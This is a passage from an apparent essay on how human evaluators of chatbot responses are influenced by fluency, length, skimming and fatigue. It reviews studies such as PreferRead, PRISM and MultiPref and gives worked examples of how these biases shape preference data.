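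This evidence suggests that ease helps a text when the reader is short of time or has little at stake, and sees no outside cause for any difficulty. Schwarz and colleagues report that people rely more on feelings of ease or difficulty when they are under time pressure or have other things on their minds. Difficulty is more likely to help when readers trust the author, expect good work in the field to be demanding, or can blame the difficulty on something else. Oppenheimer suggests that specialists may take a lack of jargon as a sign that the writer is an outsider, and jargon is easier for them to read anyway. Difficulty may also help literary works. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* cites a study in which less readable literary works tended to be more successful, perhaps because great literature is conceptually complex.

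Paid evaluators with a queue of everyday questions mostly fit the first description. A physicist comparing two physics answers may be closer to the second, so the same style could gain votes in one part of a preference dataset and lose them in another.

### Prose written or edited by language models

Language models are good at writing easy-to-read text, at least compared with much of what people write. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 native Czech speakers read pairs of passages of about 100 words each. One passage in each pair came from a collection of Czech texts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the other as a continuation of the same source. Participants said which passage was easier to read and which one a person had written.

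Participants found the human passage easier to read only about 30% of the time. The human passages include spoken language and internet posts, which are seldom as tidy as edited prose, so the gap might be smaller if they were all polished articles. Participants nevertheless tended to attribute the easier passage to a person. In the group that received no feedback, the odds of correctly identifying the human passage were about eight times as high when participants had found it easier to read. This tendency misled them in the more common case, when the AI passage was easier.

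Another group learned the right answer after every pair. They relied less on ease, with odds about 3.4 times as high, and identified 65% of the pairs correctly, compared with 55% without feedback. So people can revise what they infer from ease within 20 pairs. However, feedback on accuracy would require someone to check both texts first, whereas revealing authorship is simple.

People may like a model's style for reasons other than ease of reading. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether people prefer texts containing words that language models overuse. They compared two versions of Meta's language model Llama, one of which had training that included human preferences. That version used some words far more often, including "nuanced", "underscore" and "generalizability". They then had it write many abstracts from the same keywords and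 chose 30 pairs in which one abstract had many of these words and the other had few. Both kinds of abstract averaged about 105 words, and none contained the notorious "delve".

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, because technology companies often recruit evaluators in the Global South. They discarded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which were instructions in the middle of a text to click the left button. In the remaining 4,039 choices, participants favoured the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

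Juzek and Ward describe this preference as highly significant, but their main test treats every choice as independent, even though each participant judged up to twenty pairs. Their second analysis allows for differences between participants and pairs, but it tests the preference against zero instead of 50%. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49.3% to 55.5%, so the apparent preference could be due to chance. The preference also didn't hold for every word. In pairs where the word-heavy abstract contained "nuanced", only 46.6% of choices favoured it, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that participants may have noticed the word.

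If the preference is real, it conflicts with Oppenheimer's results, because many of these words are longer and more formal than the everyday alternatives. Juzek and Ward suggest that evaluators skimming unfamiliar material may use certain words as a proxy for quality. Like the table in a long answer, those words would be a sign of a competent writer that readers can spot without following the argument. But the preference could also come from the evaluators' age or dialect, other differences between the abstracts, or a liking for typical wording (typicality bias). The evaluators weren't asked which abstract was easier to read, so the experiment can't show whether they liked formal vocabulary or found familiar phrases easy to read.

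Text with long words can also be easy to read. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to improve 3,000 passages from papers on language technology, using prompts that their colleagues and students used for their own writing. The edited passages had longer and more complex words. Twenty researchers in the field then compared 200 pairs. Two researchers judged each pair, rating how strongly each of several statements, such as one about reading the text smoothly, applied to one passage or the other.

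| Quality | Preference for the edited passage (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.38 |
| Excitement | 0.26 |
| Authenticity | 0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.10 |

These readers found the edited texts clearer despite the longer words, perhaps because the model also repaired the surrounding sentences, or because specialists are used to such vocabulary. Miletić and Falk chose the pairs from those that the editing had changed most, so a typical edit may make less difference. In interviews afterwards, five of the researchers spoke mostly negatively about AI writing, although the ratings as a whole favoured it.

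### Credit for clarity and the mistake about truth

Clarity is part of quality, so the long calendar answer deserves credit if its headings help a reader find the rule about century years. The sentence about Russia reads as smoothly as the others, but that isn't a good reason to believe it.

The researchers who took part in Miletić and Falk's study seem to have largely separated clarity from trustworthiness. They clearly preferred the edited passages for clarity but only slightly for trustworthiness, and the latter difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Since the model was editing existing passages, their claims should have changed little, and a careful judge would have reported little difference in trust. But these researchers were specialists reading about their own field, and may be better at separating the two qualities than most evaluators. They also answered a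 separate question about each quality, whereas evaluators who record an overall preference have to combine all qualities into one judgment.

Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* that the good overall impression a fluent text makes raises evaluators' ratings of its accuracy and completeness, an instance of the halo effect. Of 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals, nine used rating scales to assess whether language models' answers were correct and complete. Readers of such papers might conclude that a model is as thorough as a doctor when it merely writes well. The warning is reasonable, but it rests on general psychological research like Reber and Schwarz's, and Elangovan and colleagues don't measure how much fluency shifted the ratings in those nine papers.

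Ease of reading can be legitimate evidence of truth. People who understand a subject can often explain it more clearly than people who don't, so clear human writing may reflect the writer's knowledge. A language model can write just as clearly when it is wrong, which weakens this evidence, just as a table is weaker evidence when tables take little effort to make. If two answers are equally fluent, ease can't decide between them. Ease is most likely to mislead an evaluator when one model writes noticeably more smoothly than another and the evaluator can't check what either has written.

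An evaluator's overall choice between two answers combines the credit she rightly gives for clarity with any she mistakenly gives because the clearer answer seems more accurate. Suppose one answer's greater clarity is worth half a point on the Bradley–Terry scale and the two answers are otherwise equally good. She should then choose the clearer one about 62% of the time. If she adds another half point because it seems more accurate, she chooses it about 73% of the time. A developer who has only her choices can't tell how much of this one-point lead comes from clarity and how much from her mistake. Asking her to rate clarity and accuracy separately would help, provided she checks the facts before rating accuracy.

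## How evaluators limit their own reading

People who compare chatbot responses often leave part of them unread, and they can't check what they haven't read. The most detailed evidence comes from PreferRead, the dataset that *Tracing How Annotators Think* introduced. It records what 300 people read while they judged 1,000 pairs of responses.

### From the prompt to the choice

The researchers took the pairs from a public Anthropic dataset in which earlier annotators had picked the more helpful reply. They recruited native English speakers on Prolific and gave each person ten pairs, and three people judged each pair. The text was blurred until participants moved the mouse over it, and the software recorded how long the pointer stayed on each word. Mouse tracking gives results similar to those from eye tracking and works on anyone's computer. It also slows people down, as some complained in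 a pilot study, so participants may have skipped words they would have read on an ordinary page.

An average item had a prompt of 84 words and two responses of about 136 words each. Participants paused on 59% of the words in the prompt and 55% of those in the responses. Readers barely pause on words such as "a" and "the", so these figures don't mean that participants missed nearly half the text.

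Participants skipped an average of 21.71 words in the response they rejected and 15.63 in the one they chose, or about 16% and 11% of a typical response. They seldom skipped words near the beginning but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in the response they rejected. The researchers excluded the longest tenth of the items, so these figures may understate how much people skip in a 500-word response.

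Participants re-read part of the text in 54% of trials. They returned to the response they chose in 38.4% of cases, to the prompt in 26.1% and to the rejected response in 25.4%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% looked at their chosen response last, which the researchers interpret as a final check before submitting.

How long an evaluator spends on a passage doesn't show whether they approve of it. One participant, judging answers to a question about flavouring beef patties, spent a long time on a remark that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, then chose the response that contained it.

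### Stopping when it seems good enough

Someone who stops reading before the end may be satisficing, which means settling for a good enough option instead of looking for the best one. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, the economist Herbert Simon describes a person who decides how good an option needs to be and takes the first one that reaches that level. For example, a house seller might accept the first offer above a certain sum. The seller then doesn't have to work out whether waiting for another offer is worth the trouble, which can be harder than the original decision. With experience, people raise the level if good options are plentiful and lower it if they are scarce.

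Jon Krosnick applied the idea to surveys in 1991. *Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022) reports that he described people who save effort by giving the same answer to several questions in a row, answering at random or agreeing with whatever the survey states.

An evaluator could satisfice by choosing the first response that seems acceptable and barely reading the other. If so, the response people read first should win more often. PreferRead participants showed no preference for the left or right response, although some may have started on the right. They seem more likely to have read parts of both and stopped when they felt sure enough which was better.

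Research on skimming suggests where such a reader stops. Duggan and Payne (2009), in *Text Skimming*, gave students articles of about 3,000 words and only enough time to read half. They propose that skimmers read a passage until it no longer yields new information fast enough, then jump to the start of the next. Eye tracking fits this account, since the students spent more time on the first half of a paragraph than on the second. They also spent more time near the top of the page.

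In one experiment, students recognised more of an article's main ideas after skimming all of it than after reading half of it at normal speed. They did no better on minor details or on conclusions they had to draw from the text. Skimming also made them more willing to accept statements about the article as true, including false ones. The advantage on main ideas disappeared in a second experiment, which compared skimming with reading half of every paragraph.

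An evaluator who skims the long calendar answer in this way would probably learn that 1900 was not a leap year in England. She could easily miss a detail such as the claim about Russia, or read it without giving it much thought. But the students were preparing for a memory test on one article at a time, so the experiment is only a rough guide to how people compare texts.

*Adaptive browsing* studied readers who had several texts on the same subject. When time was short, they spent more of it on the easier texts, and they usually came to prefer a text without explicitly comparing it with the others. If evaluators do the same, they read the easier response more thoroughly, in addition to giving it any credit for clarity. The closer reading could also hurt the easier response, because a thorough reader finds more mistakes.

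A flat fee gives evaluators another reason to stop early. PreferRead participants received $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, however long they took, so finishing in ten minutes instead of twenty raised their hourly pay from $9 to $18. Stopping to look up when Russia changed its calendar would have lowered it. Participants did have some reason to protect their approval ratings, since the study admitted only people whose previous clients had approved at least 95% of their work. But a client who can't tell a careless choice from an honest difference of opinion has little basis for rejecting it. The researchers didn't vary the pay, so we can't tell from their data how much of the skipping was due to the flat fee.

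People also differ in how readily they take shortcuts. Malaviya and colleagues asked 73 MTurk workers to write difficult questions about short Wikipedia passages, and recorded their time and keystrokes. Signs of low effort correlated with workers' scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. The workers who took the most shortcuts also tended to write easier questions. The team looked for circumstances that made shortcuts more likely, such as a difficult passage, but found no simple predictor. Writing questions differs from comparing responses, so these results are weak evidence of how many preference annotators take shortcuts.

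### Agreement among people who skip

Participants in PreferRead paused on about the same share of words whether they agreed with each other (58%) or disagreed (57%). PreferRead takes this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm annotation quality.

Stopping early often doesn't change which response an evaluator chooses. If a response gets the question wrong in its first sentence, the rest is unlikely to make up for the error, so evaluators who stop there will make the same choice as those who finish. But evaluators also agree when they all miss the same mistake.

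Suppose that everyone who notices the mistake about Russia picks the short calendar answer, and everyone else picks the long one. If a share $q$ of evaluators notice it, the probability that two of them agree is

$$P(\text{agree}) = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

| Evaluators who notice the mistake | Probability that two agree | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | Long answer |
| 50% | 50% | Even split |
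| 90% | 82% | Short answer |

Agreement between evaluators is the same whether 10% or 90% of them notice the mistake. If a company persuaded its evaluators to read more carefully, and the share who noticed the mistake rose from 10% to 50%, agreement would fall from 82% to 50% and the company might well conclude that their work had got worse.

Participants in PreferRead didn't agree much with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.25. Their choices matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of this disagreement presumably reflects different tastes.

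Re-reading was more common among participants who agreed, but other signs of extra work were more common among those who disagreed. They were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses, and they spent longer on each word (338 milliseconds against 315). Perhaps difficult pairs made people both hesitate and disagree, while easy pairs left them with a clear favourite to glance at once more. The study didn't assign participants to read in different ways, so it can't show whether more re-reading would improve their choices.

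### Skipping before or after the decision

People may reject a response because they haven't read its best part, or they may stop reading because they have already rejected it. PreferRead suggests that early rejection may be common, but its data don't settle whether it is.

Psychologists have met the same problem in experiments where hungry people choose between pictures of two snacks. People tend to look longer at the snack they choose, and usually look at it last. An influential theory, the attentional drift-diffusion model, holds that looking influences the choice. A person builds up evidence for one side or the other until it reaches a threshold, and the snack she isn't looking at counts for less. While she looks at the left one, the evidence in its favour grows on average at the rate

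$$d\,(r_{\text{left}} - \theta\, r_{\text{right}})$$

where $r_{\text{left}}$ and $r_{\text{right}}$ are the values of the two snacks, $d$ sets the overall speed, and $\theta$, between 0 and 1, discounts the snack she isn't looking at. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $d = 1$, two snacks worth 8 each give the left one an advantage of 4 while she looks at it. Two snacks worth 2 each give it an advantage of only 1. Where people look last should therefore matter more when they like both snacks.

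Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, found no such pattern in data from four earlier studies. The model also predicts that people who choose the snack they had rated lower will have looked at it for especially long, which the data didn't show either. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that people look at a snack partly because they have already decided on it but haven't yet pressed the button. This can't be the whole explanation, because their model in which looking only follows the decision didn't fully account for the looking times, and other experiments have changed people's choices by directing their gaze.

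The final glance at the chosen response in PreferRead could easily be something people do after deciding. Skipping is harder to interpret. People can recognise a picture of a chocolate bar at once, but they have to read the last paragraph of an answer to know what it says. Even if an evaluator stops because she has made up her mind, she has decided without knowing what the rest says. This does no harm if the rest is as bad as the beginning, but she chooses wrongly if she rejects a response that opens clumsily and then gives the only correct answer of the two.

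An experiment could distinguish these cases by requiring a random half of evaluators to finish both responses. If their choices hardly differed from the other half's, the skipping would be mostly harmless.

### Listening instead of reading

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, ran an experiment that comes fairly close to this, although they were studying whether preferences about text carry over to speech. They took 100 pairs of responses and had a synthetic voice read them aloud. They randomly assigned participants to read or to listen, and listeners had to play each response to the end before they could replay it or move on. The 94 people in the final sample rated each response on a slider from 1 to 100, then chose one or declared a tie.

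Readers and listeners both rated longer responses higher, but the same increase in length raised readers' ratings by 4.92 points and listeners' by 3.52. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that length is a less convenient shortcut for listeners, who can't skim a response or see how long it is.

The difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). In smaller follow-up experiments, the effect of length also varied with the voice, and it almost disappeared when participants listened to the earlier conversation as well as the responses. These results come from ratings of single responses, so they don't directly measure how often people would prefer the longer of two responses.

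If the main figures are about right, roughly 70% of the length effect remained when evaluators couldn't skip ahead. Skipping is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, although people can stop paying attention while a recording plays. Some of the remaining preference for longer responses may be reasonable, since they can contain more useful information.

Listeners and readers favoured the same response in only 53 of the 100 pairs, little better than chance, though they agreed more often when the difference in ratings was large. Readers more often explained their choices in terms of detail, and listeners in terms of helping the user. Length affected listeners less, perhaps because they had to hear everything, couldn't see how long each response was, or judged by different criteria. Requiring readers to finish a text on the screen might therefore not have the same result.

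### Explaining a choice after a swap

Some annotation projects ask evaluators to justify their choices, partly in the hope of making them more careful. But people can write a plausible justification for a choice they didn't make.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a procedure from research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice for another. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After ten of the choices, they had to explain why the response they had picked was better. In four of those ten cases, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected.

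One participant chose a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by connecting the name with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and the moon. The participant praised this response as specific and accurate.

| What the explanation drew on | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
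| The response the participant had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped response | 21.0% |
| Neither, only general praise | 35.5% |
| The participant noticed the swap | 9.0% |

People remembered more than the figure of 91% undetected implies. In about a third of the swaps, participants explained their original choice even though a different response was on the screen. They may have typed their reasons without rereading the page, which would also save effort. Some participants who hadn't objected to any swaps described them when questioned afterwards. Perhaps they had taken the swaps for a technical fault, or thought that complaining might delay their pay. Wu used language models to sort the explanations, though people checked which response each one drew on.

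The vague explanations, such as "Good response. I like it", would fit almost any answer, so a written reason isn't proof of careful reading. But Wu changed the responses only after participants had chosen, so the experiment doesn't show that their original choices were careless, or that they would have chosen differently on another day. Participants also saw only one response while they wrote their explanations, whereas many professional annotators can see both.

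Wu argues more broadly that preferences depend on how researchers ask for them. Testing that for these texts would require showing people the same pair twice. Participants matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, close to the 59% in PreferRead, which drew on the same Anthropic dataset. Both figures measure how often people agreed with a single earlier annotator about which answer was better.

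### Tired or distressed evaluators

The same evaluator may read closely in the morning and skim in the afternoon. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that changes in an evaluator's state, meaning her current mood, attention and ability to regulate her emotions, could affect preference data in a consistent direction. Their main example is an emotional one, in which people under prolonged strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation.

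They present this as a hypothesis and report no measurements of it. Most of the evidence they cite for strain comes from people who label harmful content, and they acknowledge that little is known about people who compare responses.

Collecting more choices under the same conditions wouldn't average out the effect of tiredness if it consistently pushed evaluators toward longer responses. Suppose evaluators make 20% of their choices when tired, and tiredness raises the probability of choosing the longer response by 15 percentage points. The overall probability then rises by $0.20 \times 0.15$, or 3 percentage points, regardless of the number of choices.

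Shared working conditions could also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 evaluators work in groups of 200 and choices within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the evaluators provide about as much statistical information as 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation among preference annotators.

Annotators' habits may change over a long project. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in several batches. At first, they gave the same label about 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row on average, and by the sixth and seventh batches this had risen to 1.7 to 1.9. The rise was consistent for only two of the three. Agreement fell most steeply in the later batches, when these two also gave more long runs of identical labels.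 This would fit annotators labelling with less attention, but the study had only three annotators, and they weren't comparing responses.

Broukhim and colleagues found no change in average ratings over a session of 20 pairs, although participants got faster, especially at reading. They attribute the speed to practice and suggest that sessions of up to an hour are workable. But stable averages don't show that participants read as carefully at the end as at the beginning. An evaluator who began skipping the final paragraphs after the tenth pair would miss strengths as well as mistakes, so her average might stay the same. To detect this, researchers would need to put decisive mistakes near the ends of some responses and check whether she notices fewer of them as the session goes on.

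## Text length in human comparisons

Preference datasets don't record how hard a text looked to write or whether anyone checked it, but its words are easy to count. Length is therefore the most studied sign of effort in these datasets, though also the most ambiguous.

For example, if 60 of 100 evaluators pick the long calendar answer, that figure combines the effects of the work it appears to have taken, the time it takes to read and its easily missed mistake. The figure also reflects a good reason to prefer the long answer, since a person tracing their family might use its extra information.

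### Long messages and inattentive readers

Psychologists studied how length affects readers long before chatbots, as part of research on persuasion. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) proposed two routes to persuasion, in which people either think through the arguments or rely on peripheral cues, such as how expert the speaker seems.

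Length can be one of these cues. *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) suggests that people may learn a rule that "length implies strength", because the strong arguments they have met tended to be longer and more detailed than the weak ones. The paper cites a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, in which people who seemed to be using such rules agreed more with a message with nine arguments than with one with three.

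Nine arguments may simply give a reader more reasons to agree than three do. Wood and colleagues came closer to changing length alone. They first asked 120 students in Milwaukee to list what they knew about preserving the environment and what they had done to help. A week or two later, each student read an interview in which a biology graduate student gave three arguments against preservation. The arguments were either strong or weak, and either long (about 160 words on average) or short (about 70 to 85). The long versions were wordier and more detailed but made essentially the same points, and test readers had found the two versions about equally strong and easy to understand.

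Among the students who had listed the least, those who read a long version were about 1.5 points closer to the speaker's view, on a 15-point scale, than those who read a short one. The difference was only about 0.1 points among those who had listed the most. Strong arguments persuaded this second group more than weak ones did.

The evidence that the effect of length depends on students' knowledge is weaker than it looks from these figures. Length had a statistically significant effect among the least knowledgeable students, but the difference in that effect across knowledge levels was not significant (p < 0.17), and each combination of conditions had only 8 to 14 students.

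Students at all levels of knowledge rated the speaker as somewhat more expert after a long version (p = 0.05), but they didn't rate his arguments as more valid. Length may therefore have affected their opinion of him more than their opinion of his reasoning. This resembles an effect of production effort, but nobody asked the students how much work they thought he had put in.

If evaluators follow the same rule, length should influence them more when they know little about the subject, as most people do about the history of the calendar. But the students read a single message and gave their own opinion, which is a different task from choosing the better of two texts.

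### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how the length of AI answers affects people's judgments of them. In the experiment on length, 179 people each saw a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some questions were multiple-choice, on academic and professional subjects, and others were trivia.

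The researchers varied how sure the model said it was and how much it explained. Some answers came with only a statement of confidence, about nine words in total. Others came with a short explanation, typically of 24 to 34 words, or a long one of 64 to 115 words. Each participant saw a mixture of these styles, on different questions. Participants trusted answers with a short explanation more than those with none, and trusted answers with a long explanation most. The Bayes factor for the difference between long and short explanations was 25, so the data were 25 times as likely if that difference was real as if it wasn't.

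The longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that a participant gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same sets of questions.

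A reader who trusts an answer more because its explanation is sound should gain more confidence in correct answers than in wrong ones. These participants became more confident in both, so at least some of the added trust was probably unjustified. The added confidence could have been an improvement if they had been too sceptical of answers without explanations, but in the multiple-choice experiments with the models' ordinary explanations, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

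Steyvers and colleagues found no sign that longer explanations made mistakes harder to spot. The drop from 0.57 to 0.54 was small, and a Bayes factor of about 4 to 1 favoured no change. But most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and the instructions for the trivia questions told them not to look up the answers. They could barely detect mistakes in nine-word explanations, so they had little room to do worse with hundred-word ones. An evaluator who can check a two-sentence answer but doesn't have time to check a page might well do worse with the page.

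The participants also saw only one answer to each question. An evaluator who compares two conflicting answers might choose the one with the longer explanation because she trusts it more. When both answers reach the same conclusion, as the calendar answers do, her confidence in that conclusion gives her no reason to prefer either.

### Length in the PRISM ratings

The public dataset PRISM contains many human judgements of chatbot responses, collected in late 2023 from people in many countries. Participants first said how important they found qualities such as factuality, fluency and safety in an AI system's responses. They then held about six conversations each. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant saw the answers together and rated each from 1 to 100. Most preference datasets instead record a choice between two responses.

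In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) re-analysed 29,347 of these responses, from 1,396 participants and 21 models. They compared only responses to the same message and controlled for each response's model and its position on the screen. They measured twelve features of each text and estimated how the rating changed with each feature, with the others held constant. Length had the strongest association with the ratings, although the survey did not ask about it.

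| Feature of the response | Rating points per standard deviation | Did the survey ask about a related quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | No |
| Relevance to the message | +3.69 | Yes, helpfulness |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 | No |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | No |
| Coherence | +1.58 | Yes, fluency |
| Cautionary phrases | +0.05 | Yes, safety |

Five or six points is small compared with the 52-point range of ratings in a typical conversation. The association was weaker still, at 1.84 points, when participants rated two responses from the same model later in a conversation. A model that tends to write longer responses may also handle a particular message better, and comparing the model with itself removes much of that advantage. Using length and the other features together, Chen and colleagues correctly predicted the preferred response in only 54.8% of these pairs.

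Length counted for more when the participant's message was long and when the topic was controversial. This would make sense if people value the content of longer responses, since a long message often raises several points and a controversial topic has more than one side to cover. A preference for visible effort wouldn't obviously vary in this way. But complicated messages also make responses harder to judge, which could lead people to rely more on shortcuts such as length.

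After each conversation, participants also rated their favorite response on several qualities. The longer it was compared with its rivals, the more "factual and informative" they tended to find it. This item combines two qualities: five hundred words on leap years can be more informative than two sentences without being more factual, and the long calendar answer is in fact less accurate. Chen and colleagues didn't check the facts independently, so the PRISM ratings can't show whether participants gave long responses too much credit for accuracy.

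Chen and colleagues searched the written feedback for requests about length and found that 7% of participants had asked at least once for a shorter response, and 24% had asked for a longer one. Both figures are probably far too low, because the search caught only about a fifth of the requests that a human coder found.

Chen and colleagues found that people who asked for shorter responses gave length less weight in their ratings. In the fitted model, a standard deviation of extra length raises a rating by about 2.5 points, instead of 5.6, for someone who asked for shorter responses in half of their other conversations and never asked for more detail. Requests in earlier conversations also predicted how much weight participants gave to length in later ones, so the requests didn't just reflect ratings they had already given. By contrast, the relative importance participants gave to the qualities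 in the survey did not detectably predict how much weight they gave to length. A company that wants to know whether its evaluators like long responses should probably ask them about length directly.

### Differences between datasets

The preference for longer responses is much stronger in some datasets than in others. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared PRISM, about 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, and MultiPref, in which two experts and two non-experts judged each of 10,000 pairs. For each pair, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash decide which response was more verbose and which was more concise, and compared its answers with the human choices. Their figures imply the following approximate results.

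| Dataset | The more verbose response won | The more concise response won | Pairs in which one response counted as more concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 68% | 28% | 66% |
| PRISM | 64% | 36% | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | 58% | 40% | 47% |

Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask their own questions and may know what they want from an answer, which might make them rely less on length than MultiPref's annotators, who judged responses to prompts from existing collections. But the datasets also differ in their topics and models, and possibly in how much longer one response is than the other. Findeis and colleagues warn that the same annotators may favour different traits in a different context.

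The experts and non-experts in MultiPref judged the same pairs, so differences between texts can't explain why their choices differed. Experts chose the more verbose response about 66% of the time and non-experts about 69%. This fits Wood and colleagues' finding that knowledgeable readers responded less to length, but the gap is small. The experts still clearly favoured verbose responses, so either they shared most of the bias or many of the longer responses were better.

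Verbose responses also tend to have other attractive features. In the Chatbot Arena data, structured formatting was associated with winning about as strongly as verbosity was, and Gemini often judged the same response to be verbose, well structured and factually correct. Findeis and colleagues think that these traits often do occur together, but that Gemini may exaggerate how often. Their results are correlations, so some of the apparent preference for verbosity could be a preference for headings, examples or accuracy.

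The effect looks smaller still in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset from which PreferRead took its pairs. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that the chosen texts were on average only 2.87 words (16 characters) longer than the rejected ones, and called this a modest bias. The texts appear to include the earlier conversation, which is the same for both texts in a pair. Including it would not change the difference in words, but would make that difference a smaller percentage of the text's length.

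An average difference in words can't be compared directly with a win rate. Suppose that one response in every pair is $d$ words longer than the other and that evaluators choose the longer one with probability $p$. The average difference between chosen and rejected responses is then

$$pd - (1-p)d = d(2p-1)$$

An average of 2.87 means that the longer response wins about 53% of the time if the two differ by 50 words, but about 64% of the time, as in PRISM, if they differ by only 10. Oprea and Bâra report that most pairs in HH-RLHF differ very little in length, so the small average may come partly from the pairs and doesn't prove that these annotators cared less about length than others did. Oprea and Bâra also report a weak tendency for longer texts to win, but the pairs include potentially harmful requests, for which a longer answer isn't obviously better.

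### When people seem to want both

OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT warned evaluators against rambling answers, and Chen and colleagues found that at least 12% of PRISM participants praised a response for being brief. Yet longer responses tend to win in all these datasets. Several explanations could reconcile these findings.

People differ in how they feel about length. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight participants gave to length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. These weights are in units of each person's own spread of ratings, so they aren't comparable with the points in the table of features. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants would tend to prefer the shorter response. Their choices would hardly show in the average, and a language model trained on everyone's combined choices could learn to write longer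 responses than they like.

A response can also be short without being concise, since people usually call a text concise only if it leaves out nothing important. In the Chatbot Arena pairs, Gemini labelled one response as more verbose 96% of the time but one as more concise only 47% of the time, perhaps because the shorter response was often incomplete. Gemini's conciseness labels may be unreliable, however. When two of the researchers labelled 101 of the pairs themselves, their combined verdict on whether conciseness was relevant matched Gemini's in only 59% of cases.

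Evaluators could consistently favour both length and conciseness, if conciseness means having little padding. They might choose the less padded of two 100-word responses, but also choose the longer of two unpadded responses because it covers more. An analysis that counts only words would detect the preference for length but miss the preference for less padding.

The effect of length may also reverse beyond a certain point. The median response in PRISM had 57 words, so its participants mostly compared short paragraphs with slightly longer ones. Suppose answers of 50, 150 and 500 words have Bradley–Terry scores of 0, 1 and 0.5. Evaluators would then prefer the 150-word answer to the 50-word one about 73% of the time, and to the 500-word one about 62% of the time. A dataset with only the first pairing would suggest that these evaluators like long answers, while a dataset with only the second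 would suggest that they like short ones. PRISM's results are therefore weak evidence of whether its participants would have preferred the long calendar answer.

### Separating the explanations

These datasets rule out some simple explanations. Shorter responses don't win more often than longer ones, so evaluators can't mainly be trying to save reading time. Saving time may still count against long responses, as long as something else counts more in their favor. The preference for longer responses also can't come only from better models writing longer responses, because PRISM participants tended to prefer the longer of two responses even when both came from the same model.

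It is much harder to tell how much of the remaining effect comes from useful content and how much from effort bias. Suppose two groups of evaluators compare the same long and short answers. The invented figures below show how much each influence contributes to the long answer's lead on the Bradley–Terry scale.

| Influence | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Useful extra information | +0.9 | +0.2 |
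| Apparent work by the writer | 0 | +0.5 |
| Mistakes that evaluators missed | 0 | +0.2 |
| Extra reading time | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total lead | +0.7 | +0.7 |

Both groups choose the long answer about 67% of the time, close to the figure for MultiPref. Group A has good reasons for its preference, while most of Group B's preference comes from effort bias. Collecting more choices of the same kind would make the 67% estimate more precise but would not show which group the evaluators resemble.

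Asking evaluators for their reasons might not help much either. PRISM participants rated how much each quality in the survey had influenced their choice. These ratings closely followed how well they thought the response did on that quality, and had little to do with its measured length. Someone who finds a long response more informative will probably say she chose it for that reason, even if it only looked thorough.

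The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues comes closest to isolating an error, because the researchers knew which answers were correct and found that longer explanations raised confidence in wrong ones too. But the longer explanations also contained more reasons and detail, and the researchers didn't ask participants how much work the explanations seemed to involve. The results therefore don't show whether people trusted the length itself, the apparent work behind it or the plausible reasons.

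The preference datasets offer even less evidence about missed mistakes, since none of these analyses recorded which mistakes each response contained. Researchers could look for this effect by fact-checking a sample of responses from PRISM or MultiPref. If evaluators overlook mistakes in long texts, a long response should lose fewer votes for a serious mistake than a short response does.

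## Telling a bias from a reasonable preference

Suppose 55 of 100 evaluators choose the long calendar answer over the short one. The long answer may be slightly better, or it may be worse and have won narrowly because of effort bias. The equation below illustrates how both could happen. Its numbers are invented, and it is not a published model.

If A is the short answer and B the long one, then

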